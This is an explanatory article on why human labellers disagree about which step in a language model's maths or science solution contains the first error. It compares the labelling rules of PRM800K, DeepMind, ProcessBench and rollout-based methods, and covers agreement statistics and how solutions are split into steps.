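# When labellers disagree about whether a reasoning step contains an error

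## Step labels and the ways two labellers can differ

Large language models usually solve mathematical and scientific problems by writing out their reasoning before they give an answer. People who train or test these models often need to know where the reasoning first went wrong, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and one mistake can ruin an otherwise sound argument. They therefore divide each solution into steps, often one line each, and pay people, called labellers, to judge each step. Each judgement is a step label, and the written instructions on which steps count as wrong are the labelling rule.

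Careful labellers often give the same step different labels, either because one of them made a mistake or because the labelling rule allows both labels. Correcting the label fixes a mistake, but it achieves little when the rule allows both, because the next pair of labellers will disagree in the same way.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had labellers paid by OpenAI choose among three labels for each step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, made the scheme widely known. A step is labelled neutral if it is reasonable, correct and easy to check, and correct ("positive" in the paper) if it also moves the solution forward. Every other step is labelled wrong ("negative"). Suppose a labeller applies these definitions to a short solution for the area of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and one side 2 longer than the other.

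| Step | What the solution states | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let w be the shorter side. | neutral | Sound, but no progress yet |
| 2 | The longer side is w + 2, so 2w + 2(w + 2) = 20. | correct | Turns the problem into an equation |
| 3 | So 4w + 2 = 20. | wrong | The left side should be 4w + 4 |
| 4 | So w = 4.5. | none | Comes after the first wrong step |

Step 4 has no label because it is unclear what a label would mean. The algebra from step 3 to step 4 is correct, but the answer is wrong because the shorter side is 4. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for recording only the position of the first wrong step. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first wrong step for most of their data, partly to limit the cost. The label for step 1 is also open to dispute. A labeller who counts naming the unknown as progress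 would mark the step correct, and the short definitions above do not rule that out.

The main use of step labels is to train a process reward model, a model that scores the steps of new solutions. During training it receives a problem and the solution up to some step, and it outputs a probability for each possible label. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the labeller's choice becomes more probable. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the individual steps were correct. Three steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10 give about 0.09, so one doubtful step sinks the solution. They generated many solutions to each test problem, kept the one with the highest score, and got the right final answer on 78.2% of problems. A reward model trained only on final answers did worse. (Some researchers use the same name for models that estimate the chance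 of eventually reaching the right answer, which is a different quantity.)

Step labels also serve as an answer key for testing. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), for example, a model has to name the first wrong step in a solution and is scored on whether it picks the step that human labellers picked. One of that paper's two test sets is Hard2Verify, which *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes as 200 model-written proofs for 80 competition problems, with a label on every step. If the labelling rule allowed two labels for a step but the answer key has only one, a model that gives the other loses a point without having made an error.

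Human labels are expensive, so many projects now generate step labels automatically. A common method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. This fraction measures whether the solution can still reach the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. For example, a model continuing from step 3 above might correct the error. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) still describes human labels as the benchmark for automatic methods, so disagreements among labellers also affect the automatic labels.

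### Four reasons for different labels

The closest precedent for sorting these disagreements comes from natural language inference, a task in which labellers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, traced disagreements to uncertain meaning in the sentences, gaps in the guidelines, and habits of the labellers. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, similarly divided the sources of disagreement in language tasks generally into the data, the task, and the labellers. A slightly different division helps for step labels, because two habits of labellers need different remedies and because mathematics includes claims whose truth none of the labellers can determine.

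- A labeller missed something. *Example:* one labeller reads step 3 above as 4w + 4 = 20 and marks it correct.
- A labeller applied a private standard against a clear rule. *Example:* the rule lets solutions omit routine algebra, but a labeller marks such a step wrong because she would have taken a mark off a student for it.
- The rule permits both labels. *Example:* the rule counts "insufficiently justified" steps as wrong, and a step asserts without proof the true claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39.
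- Nobody present knows whether the claim is true. *Example:* a step in a research-level proof relies on an inequality that neither labeller can prove or refute.

From the labels alone all four look the same, with one person writing "correct" and the other "wrong".

### A test for an unclear rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish projects designed to record what different people believe from those designed to have everyone apply one stated standard. Step labelling is normally the second kind. In such a project, they argue, a disagreement means either that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate.

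To tell whether a disagreement comes from a labeller mistake or an unclear rule, suppose that both labellers agree on every fact about the step, including what it asserts, what the earlier steps established, whether the claim is true, and what the writer left out. If the rule then allows only one label, the labeller who chose the other made a mistake. If it allows both, the rule is unclear and neither labeller made a mistake.

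The labeller who misread step 3 fails this test as soon as someone points to the equation. The labeller with the private standard also fails it, because she misread or set aside the rule, although she missed nothing in the solution. In the prime-number example, the labellers can agree that the claim is true, that the solution contains no proof of it, and that checking it takes forty small calculations. They can still disagree about whether the claim is "insufficiently justified", and no further fact about the step will settle the disagreement.

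When nobody knows whether a claim is true, the labellers cannot yet agree on all the facts, so the test needs extending. They can ask which label the rule would give if the claim were true, and which it would give if the claim were false. A rule that counts every unproved claim as wrong gives the same label both times, so the labellers do not need to know whether the claim is true. If the label depends on the claim's truth, the two answers differ, and the labellers cannot resolve their disagreement until someone settles the mathematics, even if the rule is perfectly clear.

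A project can turn an unclear rule into a clear one, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They asked physicists to find the first false step in model-written solutions to hard physics problems. In a pilot with six labellers, the largest source of disagreement in discussion was exploratory reasoning, where a solution starts on an approach and then drops it as inadequate. A labeller could reasonably call that an error or a normal part of solving a problem. The rule that came out of the pilot counts a false claim made along the way as an error, but not the dropped approach itself. A solution that tries conservation of energy and then abandons it passes as long as it applied the principle correctly. Under this rule, a labeller who marks a harmless false start as wrong is making a mistake, whereas before the pilot the same label would have been defensible.

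Röttger and colleagues also have experimental evidence that the wording of the rule can cause disagreement. They randomly assigned people to groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Two of the groups judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition. Average agreement was 93.7% with the guidelines and 72.5% without them. Because assignment was random and the posts were the same, careless labellers are unlikely to explain the difference. Hate speech leaves far more room for opinion than algebra does, so the gap for step labels would probably be smaller.

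Ambiguous solutions can make it harder to separate facts from the rule, as the test requires. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats ambiguous content and underspecified guidelines as separate sources of disagreement, and suggests clearer instructions as a remedy for underspecified guidelines. The distinction matters less for step labels, because labellers can agree as a fact that a step has two natural readings. They then need the rule to specify whether to take the charitable reading, take the literal one, or mark the step wrong for being ambiguous. If it specifies none of these, the rule is unclear for that step.

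The objection is harder to answer for words such as "obvious". Jiang and de Marneffe describe an item in which about forty thousand people had squeezed into a venue, probably a stadium. Labellers had to decide whether it followed that the place "doesn't hold many people". Three said it followed and two said the opposite. All five saw the number but differed over what counts as many. Under the test, a labelling rule containing such a word counts as unclear. That seems right to methodologists who want one stated standard, but the drawback is that almost every rule is then unclear somewhere. Röttger and colleagues concede this when they write that fully comprehensive guidelines can only be approximated.

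A contested step is one on which labellers still differ after each has seen the other's reasons. The rule may be unclear, or a labeller may be persisting in a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) counted a label as an error only if the labeller who gave it no longer accepted the reasoning behind it when shown everyone's explanations at least a month later. This procedure catches oversights well. It is worse at catching private standards, because a labeller who sincerely holds one will probably endorse the same label again. Somebody has to check those cases against the text of the rule.

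### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, written p_o, is the share of steps that two labellers give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the labellers are careless. If nearly every step is correct, two people who mark almost everything correct without reading it will agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

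κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the two labellers worked independently, each keeping their own overall proportions of labels. It equals the sum, over all labels, of the share of steps to which one labeller gives that label multiplied by the other labeller's share. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose labellers A and B each label the same 100 steps, and each marks 90 of them correct.

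| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 90 of 100 steps, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.90. Each marks 90% of the steps correct, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had marked half the steps correct, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

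Statisticians call this drop the kappa paradox, and some regard it as a defect. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, in which three people read spine scans, adds Gwet's AC₁, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when one label dominates. For the table above it is about 0.88, twice the kappa for the same labels. With step labels, though, the low kappa is a useful warning. Of the 15 steps that at least one labeller marked as wrong, both marked only 5. For finding errors, that matters more than the 85 steps both labellers accepted. It is sensible to publish raw agreement next to the corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, and preferably the whole table.

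Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. For A and B it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of labellers, allows missing labels, and can count a split between correct and wrong as more serious than one between correct and neutral.

Whichever agreement figure a project reports, it matters what the labellers were agreeing about. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of labellers agreed roughly twice as often on whether a solution contained an error as on exactly which step contained it.

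Neither kappa nor alpha shows why labellers differ. The ten disagreements in the table could all come from A getting tired towards the end of the day, or all from a rule that doesn't cover omitted proofs, and neither statistic would change. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. In one item from Jiang and de Marneffe, the first sentence states that 58% of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the second repeats this but adds "said the report". On a strict reading the second doesn't follow from the first, which mentions no report, but 97 of 100 labellers marked it as following.

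## What labelling instructions count as an error

Whether a label is a mistake depends on the wording of the labelling rule, and projects have given their labellers quite different rules. The same step can be labelled correct in one dataset and wrong in another even when nobody disputes the mathematics. Many current rules come from two projects. In 2022, DeepMind researchers asked labellers to find the first "major mistake" in solutions to grade-school word problems, and in 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset with much longer labelling instructions. Some later projects kept a term from these instructions but changed its meaning.

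### OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues published the full instructions with the data. The instructions call correct steps Great, neutral steps Okay and wrong steps Bad. A step is Great if everything it states is true, a labeller can verify it, it fits the steps before it, and a smart person might reasonably try it.

OpenAI gave labellers about 30 seconds to verify each step, or longer if they were rusty in a subject such as trigonometry. They could use a calculator for simple arithmetic and look up a theorem if a quick web search would find it. If they needed pencil and paper, they had to mark the step Bad even if it turned out to be true, because the writer had not explained it well enough.

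Suppose a solution states, without any working, that

(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3)(x + 4) = x⁴ + 10x³ + 35x² + 50x + 24

This is true, but few people can confirm it in their heads in half a minute, so most labellers who follow the instructions will mark it wrong. A step labelled wrong in PRM800K is therefore not always false, and a process reward model trained on such labels will learn to give low scores to some true statements. That may suit a developer who wants solutions people can follow, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the score as the probability that the step is true.

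The time limit also makes the label depend on the labeller. One person multiplies out the brackets in her head and marks the step correct, while another needs paper and marks it wrong. They agree on every fact about the step and both have followed the rule, so the rule is unclear for this step, even though it allows each of them only one label.

OpenAI was more lenient about failed attempts. A step can be Great even if its approach won't work, as long as that isn't immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted its models to learn to recover from ideas that don't work. A step is Bad if its approach is unreasonable for the problem or if it sends the solution in circles. Yeadon and colleagues ended up with a similar rule for physics.

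Okay steps are true and reasonable but add nothing. They repeat the problem, offer encouragement, or stall. OpenAI's example of stalling is a solution that looks for the last digit of 2^10000 by listing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. The first few lines are Great because they build up a pattern. Once there are enough lines to show that the last digits repeat, further lines are only Okay. OpenAI told labellers that the switch from Great to Okay could reasonably come anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10, so two careful labellers can differ on several lines in a row.

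OpenAI left other gray areas to labellers' judgement. In a problem about factorials, a step that writes out n! = 1 × 2 × … × n may be Great, because recalling the definition is a first move towards the solution, or Okay, because everyone knows it. A chatty remark such as "Hey, listen, this was great!" may be Okay or Bad, depending on what the labeller thinks of the tone. OpenAI asked labellers to choose any label they could justify and told them they did not have to be fully systematic. If the instructions did not cover a step, labellers could choose Unsure, and OpenAI would review the step and update the instructions.

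In these gray areas, a split between Great and Okay matters little if the developers later count neutral steps as correct, which was the best of the scoring methods that Lightman and colleagues compared. A split between Okay and Bad matters more because, for most of the dataset, labelling ended at the first wrong step. A labeller who marked the chatty remark Bad therefore left every later step unlabelled.

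The instructions include a worked example that shows where an omission counts as an error. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, which has the solutions 0 and −1.

| Step | Label in the instructions |
|---|---|
| The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0. | correct |
| If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0. | correct, or perhaps neutral |
| Answer: x = −1 | wrong |

The division passes because it is true as stated, though a labeller may prefer to mark it neutral, since it leaves some confusion about the case x = 0. The solution fails only if it ends without returning to that case, and OpenAI had labellers check for completeness at the answer line. OpenAI treated proofs the same way. A proof that the solutions are integers fails at its last line if it considers only x = −1, but every step passes if the writer adds that the remaining case, x = 0, is also an integer.

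A teacher might well mark the division as the error, because students typically lose the root there, but under OpenAI's rule a labeller who did so would be wrong. If the solution says only "divide by x to get x + 1 = 0", without the condition that x ≠ 0, the step is false and the first error is the division itself, one line earlier.

### Major mistakes and missing justifications

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave the DeepMind labellers a much shorter definition. A step contains a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if the solution can no longer reach the right answer without undoing that step. The definition doesn't require a step to be explained, to be easy to check or to make progress. The expansion of the four brackets passes because it is true and the solution can still reach the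 right answer from it, and so does a step that merely repeats the problem.

The two halves of this definition can pick out different steps. One sample solution in the paper is for a problem about a bird that flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and then 110 miles south again. The problem asks for the distance between the bird's two homes, which is 374 miles. The solution adds up all three flights, correctly states that the bird travels 446 miles in total, and then gives 446 as the answer. A labeller looking for incorrect information will accept the addition and mark the final answer, but a labeller looking for a step that has to be undone could reasonably mark the addition.

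Labellers could also take "incorrect" very literally. In another sample, a labeller marked as the first error a step that correctly calculates the price of 60 cookies at $0.10 each as $6. The only visible fault is that a calculator expression embedded in the text has 0.1000000000000002 instead of 0.10.

For harder problems the most widely borrowed definition is more recent. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, assembled 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which human experts had marked the earliest error. Zheng and colleagues gave the experts four types of error to look for:

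- mathematical errors, such as wrong calculations or misapplied formulas
- logical errors, such as invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands a concept or the problem
- completeness errors, where it leaves out crucial conditions, constraints or necessary justifications "that affect the solution's validity"

The list was not meant to be exhaustive, and the experts, who had doctoral-level training in mathematics, could also rely on their own judgement.

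The fourth type makes this definition broader than DeepMind's, because a step can now be wrong for what it leaves out. OpenAI's labellers considered how long a reader would need to check the step, while these experts considered whether the argument was still valid without the missing part. Most of them would probably accept the expansion of the four brackets, since the omitted working is routine. It is harder to judge a solution that asserts a true claim without proving it, because the definition doesn't specify whether "validity" requires a complete argument or only a correct conclusion.

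This uncertainty affects how to read one of the main results. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set of competition problems. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models make more reasoning errors on hard problems even when they get the answer right. That is plausible, but part of the increase may come from the rule, because solutions to hard problems need more justifications and so have more to leave out. The experts did not have to record the type of error, so we can't tell from the labels how many of these solutions contain a false statement and how many only lack a justification.

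The materials labellers can consult also affect the labels. OpenAI showed its labellers the correct final answer but no model solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. DeepMind supplied a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues added one after their experts reported hesitating when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves. A labeller with a reference solution can confirm an unexplained claim by finding it there, but to a labeller without one the claim may look impossible to verify, which makes it wrong under OpenAI's rule.

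The final answer alone can also influence labellers. In the second, much larger phase of PRM800K, only 13.2% of solutions reached the correct answer, so labellers usually knew there was an error somewhere and may have been suspicious of steps they would otherwise have accepted.

### Judging a step by its continuations

Instead of using a written rule, Math-Shepherd's automatic method counts a step as good if the model's continuations from it, called rollouts, often reach the known answer. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used 16 rollouts per step to label solutions to problems that include images. If 12 of the 16 reach the right answer, the share of correct rollouts is 0.75.

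This resembles the second half of DeepMind's definition, which also depends on whether the solution can still reach the right answer. But a DeepMind labeller considers whether that is possible without undoing the step, while a model in a rollout can undo the step or reach the right answer by luck.

Another of the DeepMind samples shows that a false step can still be followed by a correct final answer. A boat takes in two litres of water for every ten feet, and the problem asks how much it has taken in after 80 feet. In the solution, the boat takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres for every ten feet. This is false, and a labeller marked the step as the first error. A few lines later the solution arrives at 1.6 litres, but it then gives the final answer as 16, which is correct. If a model produced this continuation as one of the 16 rollouts, it would count in favour of the false step.

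Some evidence suggests that the two definitions give similar labels on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model using only final answers, so every step of a solution received the same label, based on whether that solution's final answer was correct. The model's predictions still agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. The researchers caution that this may be specific to their grade-school problems. The figures from Zheng and colleagues support this caution, because a right answer is much weaker evidence of correct steps when half of the solutions that reach it contain an error.

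Rollouts avoid arguments about wording, but their labels can still vary between runs. If the model has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer from a step, the share of correct answers over 16 rollouts has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125, so one run might give 6 out of 16 and the next 10 out of 16. The share also depends on the model's ability, so a true and useful step will get a low score if the model can't finish the problem.

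### What "neutral" means

Datasets with three labels usually call the middle one neutral, but define it differently. Even Lightman and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their instructions, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, while in the main text of the paper the label indicates ambiguity, and a neutral step may be "subtly misleading" or a technically valid but poor suggestion. A labeller who had read only the main text might use neutral for a doubtful step that should be marked wrong under the instructions.

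At least one later dataset kept the instructions' meaning of "neutral". For *PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), people labelled model-written solutions to problems about quantities in text. They marked steps "neutral" if they were correct but didn't help to reach the conclusion, and "wrong" if they were irrelevant. *PSPO* uses the probability of the "correct" label alone as the reward for a step, so a harmless restatement lowers the reward, whereas it does not lower the score in the method that worked best for OpenAI.

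Chen and colleagues, who also had the language model GPT-4o label steps, define a neutral step as one that is relevant but contains "minor flaws or gaps". They then reduced the three labels to two by counting a neutral step as correct if the solution reached the right final answer and wrong if it did not. The same slightly flawed step can therefore receive opposite labels in two solutions with different final answers.

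A third meaning comes from work on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and command lines. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps taken by such agents. Their neutral label covers exploratory steps, which are reasonable but have little effect on progress. For example, opening a valid web address is neutral even if the page is missing, because the agent could not have known. Redundant restatements are neutral, as in PRM800K, but so are actions whose outcome is unclear. Repeating a failed action without changing the strategy is labelled wrong.

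Researchers sometimes combine datasets to get more training data, but with these three they would first need to convert the labels to a common scheme. Chen and colleagues label a step with a small gap as neutral, whereas under OpenAI's instructions it would be correct if a reader could check it quickly and wrong otherwise. Pooling the neutral labels without converting them would teach a model that harmless steps, slightly faulty steps and unlucky steps belong in the same category.

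### Steps after the first error

Labelling instructions also need a rule for the steps after the first error. Most projects either stop labelling at the first error, mark later steps wrong if they depend on it, or don't specify how to label later steps. DeepMind marked all later steps wrong, whether or not they depended on the error.

Stopping at the first error saved OpenAI money and allowed a fairer comparison between training on step labels and training on final answers. When a solution's answer is wrong, both kinds of training data show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the mistake's position. If labellers had continued past the first error, the step labels would have contained even more information, and the comparison would have been harder to interpret.

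Uesato and colleagues also asked labellers to mark only the first major mistake. They then automatically labelled every earlier step correct, and the mistaken step and everything after it incorrect. Each label therefore describes the whole solution up to that point, so a true step can be labelled "incorrect" because it follows a mistake.

Fan and colleagues wanted a label for every step because an agent's task can take many steps, and some of its actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone. Their rule also counts steps that depend on an earlier mistake as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. This prevents a later step from being labelled correct merely because it follows logically from a false result.

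Zheng and colleagues recorded only the position of the earliest error, because they too found it unclear how to label valid algebra that starts from a wrong value. Their labels therefore don't indicate whether the steps after the first error are correct.

The following solution is a shortened version of one in PRM800K. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000.

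| Step | Stop at first error | All later steps wrong | Dependent steps wrong | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We want the largest whole number that divides both 20! and 200,000. | neutral | correct | neutral | no error |
| 2. 200,000 = 2⁹ × 5⁴. | wrong | wrong | wrong | first error |
| 3. In 20!, the prime 2 appears 18 times as a factor and 5 appears 4 times. | none | wrong | correct | undefined |
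| 4. So the greatest common factor is 2⁹ × 5⁴. | none | wrong | wrong | undefined |
| 5. This equals 320,000. | none | wrong | wrong | undefined |

The mistake is in step 2, since 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵. Step 3 is true and doesn't use the mistake, yet it has a different entry in each column. Step 5 multiplies correctly but uses the wrong factorization from step 2. The labellers made no mistakes in any column, and two people trained on different projects could disagree about how to label step 3 even if they agreed on the mathematics.

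Stopping early can waste a lot of usable material. The original solution has 16 steps, and the labeller stopped at the third. Of the 13 steps without a label, 11 do not use the faulty factorization, and most of them work out the prime factors of 20! correctly.

Marking only the dependent steps keeps this material, but labellers then have to decide which steps depend on the mistake. Fan and colleagues' wording is ambiguous here. Step 3 moves to an independent part of the task, which ends the penalty, and step 4 then brings back the wrong factorization. The obvious reading is that step 4 is wrong because it depends on the mistake, but a labeller who takes the wording literally could argue that the penalty had already ended.

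The conventions also differ on how to label a step that repairs an earlier mistake. OpenAI's instructions allow such a step to be labelled Great if nobody noticed the mistake at the time, and Fan and colleagues list it among the correct steps. DeepMind's automatic filling-in labels it incorrect because the solution up to that point still contains a major mistake. This is a drawback for a developer who wants models to catch their own errors, because such labels don't train a reward model to score the correction highly.

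Recent work on mathematics and physics mostly records the first error, as do Zheng and colleagues, Yeadon and colleagues, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. Hard2Verify is an exception, with a label on every step. Later work, such as the work on agents, uses PRM800K's three-label scheme mainly in modified forms. None of the later criteria described here includes the 30-second limit.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

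Labellers judge each step as a unit, so how a project divides a solution into steps can change the labels even if the rule and the text stay the same. The simplest method is to start a new step at each line break, and Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line for this purpose. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind report that the method occasionally produced faulty steps. In one solution about animals on a beach, a blank line before the final answer was treated as a step, and a labeller marked it as the first error. They note that they would have accepted the solution.

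Zheng and colleagues had a different problem. Their solutions came from twelve models, some of which put a break after every short phrase while others wrote long paragraphs containing several inferences. The researchers replaced all the breaks with spaces and then had a language model insert new ones at more even intervals. This model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers dropped those whose final answer had changed.

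Even with this treatment, a step can contain both true and false claims. In one of their examples, the problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The third step starts with a true statement, that the cosine is symmetric about 180°. It then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to replace cos 208° with cos(−28°), so the whole step is wrong. If the solution had been split after the statement about symmetry, that statement would have been a correct third step and the first error would have been in step four.

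The size of the steps matters most under OpenAI's time limit. Suppose the solution with the four brackets shows its working in three lines:

- (x + 1)(x + 4) = x² + 5x + 4
- (x + 2)(x + 3) = x² + 5x + 6
- The product of these is x⁴ + 10x³ + 35x² + 50x + 24.

A labeller might take a minute to check this as a single step, and she would have grounds to mark it wrong. If it were split into three steps, she could easily check at least the first two within the limit. Combining steps can also hide neutral labels. Many labellers would mark "Let w be the shorter side" as neutral by itself, but when it shares a step with a useful equation, it becomes part of a step marked correct.

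How a solution is cut into steps also affects its score. If a process reward model gives each of ten steps a probability of 0.98, the product is about 0.82. If the same solution is cut into five steps, each with the same probability, the product is about 0.90. Li and colleagues point out that this favours short solutions, and they correct for it by taking the t-th root of the product, where t is the number of steps. Both versions then score 0.98.

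*AutoPRM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits a problem into smaller questions, with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how many. It counts the solution to each question as correct if the answer matches a reference, so it misses any error in the working that doesn't change the answer. Larger questions give errors more chances to cancel out. For agents, Fan and colleagues treat each message from the agent as one step. A message may contain a claim, a plan and an instruction to a tool, and the labeller has to give all of it one label.

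### Five steps compared

The table applies four definitions to steps of different kinds. The polynomial expansion is the one above, without its working. The attempt at factoring x² + x − 1 is reasonable, although the polynomial has no factors with whole-number coefficients. The correction comes from a solution that had earlier claimed 200,000 = 2⁹ × 5⁴. The entries for rollouts are estimates because they depend on the model.

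| Step | PRM800K | Major mistake (DeepMind) | ProcessBench | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the problem in other words | neutral | correct | no error | About the same as starting afresh |
| States the expansion of the four brackets without working | wrong for most labellers | correct | No error, unless the labeller considers the working necessary | High, since the result is true |
| "Let's try to factor x² + x − 1 using whole numbers." | correct | Correct, unless the labeller thinks the solution has to undo it | Left to the labeller, as no listed type clearly fits | High if the model soon tries another method |
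| "For every 10 feet, the boat takes in 2/10 = 0.2 litres." | wrong | wrong | error | Low, but above zero if some rollouts recover |
| "The factorization above is wrong. It should be 2⁶ × 5⁵." | Correct if the labeller missed the earlier mistake, otherwise no label | wrong | undefined | High |

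## Skipped justifications and claims that are true but unproved

When a step makes a claim, a labeller can ask three different questions about it:

- Is the claim true?
- Does it follow from the earlier steps, by the reason the solution gives if it gives one?
- Has the solution written out enough to show that it follows?

Many disputes about skipped justifications arise because the labellers are answering different questions from among these. In the table, the first step is from the rectangle problem and the second is the expansion of the four brackets. The last two concern non-negative numbers a, b and c that add up to 3.

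| Step | True? | Follows? | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4w + 2 = 20, so w = 4.5. | no | yes | yes |
| The expansion of the four brackets, without working | yes | yes | no |
| "By symmetry, ab + bc + ca is largest at a = b = c." | yes | no | no |
| "By symmetry, a² + b² + c² is largest at a = b = c." | no | no | no |

A justification gap occurs where the written argument does not establish a claim that may still be true. The expansion and the claim about ab + bc + ca are both examples. A gap is an acceptable omission if the intended reader can fill it at once and the rule therefore tolerates it. With no time limit, most labellers would call the expansion an acceptable omission, but they are likely to disagree about the symmetry step.

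### One inference, two conclusions

Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible value of ab + bc + ca. The solution states that by symmetry the maximum is at a = b = c, and gives the answer 3. This answer is right. Squaring a + b + c = 3 gives

9 = (a² + b² + c²) + 2(ab + bc + ca)

and a² + b² + c² is never smaller than ab + bc + ca, because the difference between them is half of (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)². So 9 is at least 3(ab + bc + ca), and ab + bc + ca can't exceed 3, the value it has at a = b = c = 1.

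Now suppose another problem asks for the largest value of a² + b² + c² under the same conditions, and the solution uses the same sentence. The value is 3 at a = b = c = 1, but 9 at a = 3, b = c = 0. By the equation above, a² + b² + c² equals 9 − 2(ab + bc + ca), so it is smallest exactly where ab + bc + ca is largest, and the solution has found the minimum instead of the maximum.

Symmetry doesn't justify either conclusion. It implies only that swapping the three numbers at a maximum gives another maximum. The sum of squares, for example, has maxima at (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). To conclude from symmetry that a = b = c, the writer would also have to show that there is only one maximum, and neither solution does.

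A labeller who grades claims marks the step correct in the first problem and wrong in the second, while one who grades inferences marks it wrong in both. They disagree only about the first problem, so comparing labellers mainly on false steps would rarely reveal that they were applying different standards.

The choice also affects what a process reward model learns. If labellers grade claims, they mark the same sentence correct in one solution and wrong in the other, and the model can match the labels only by working out or guessing where the maximum is. If they grade inferences instead, the model can learn to give the sentence a low score in both.

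"Follows" has to mean "follows from the reason the solution gives." If it meant only that the claim can be derived from the problem's conditions, the claim about ab + bc + ca would follow too, since the short argument above derives it. So would every other provable claim, and asking whether a claim follows would add almost nothing to asking whether it is true.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The solution argues that a certain set of numbers can't contain both d and −d, and later treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The inference is invalid because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second, though the nonzero numbers in the problem's set may still all have the same sign.

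Some written rules leave it unclear which question the labeller should answer. Hard2Verify instructs models to accept a step if all its content is correct and logically consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. Consistency is a weak requirement, because a true claim can't contradict other true claims, however poorly the writer supports it. The step about ab + bc + ca passes if its "content" is only the location of the maximum, but fails if the content includes the claim that symmetry is a sufficient reason.

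Barkallah and colleagues tested their own method on the same dataset, but told the model that gives the final labels to reject "an unjustified load-bearing claim", meaning an unproved claim that the rest of the solution needs. Under that instruction, the symmetry step should be marked wrong. If the people who labelled Hard2Verify accepted steps like it, a model that follows the instruction will lose points on those steps.

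### Critical errors and justification gaps

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had language models write solutions to olympiad problems, check them, and revise them in response to the check. Their instructions for checking sort every fault into one of two categories:

- A critical error is one that "breaks the logical chain of the proof". It may be a fallacy, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, or a factual error, such as 2 + 3 = 6.
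- A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is "incomplete, hand-wavy, or lacks sufficient rigor".

The category determines how the checking model treats the rest of the solution. After a critical error, the model ignores later steps that rely on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. After a justification gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and checks everything that follows, whereas in most of PRM800K a gap would prevent the later steps from being judged.

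The symmetry step for ab + bc + ca fits both definitions, because it is a fallacy (the reason doesn't support the conclusion) and also a correct conclusion with an incomplete argument. One labeller could call it a critical error and leave the next five steps unchecked, while another calls it a gap and checks them all. The sum-of-squares step is a critical error to anyone who knows its conclusion is false, but it looks like a gap to someone who hasn't solved the problem, because as far as they know the conclusion "may be correct".

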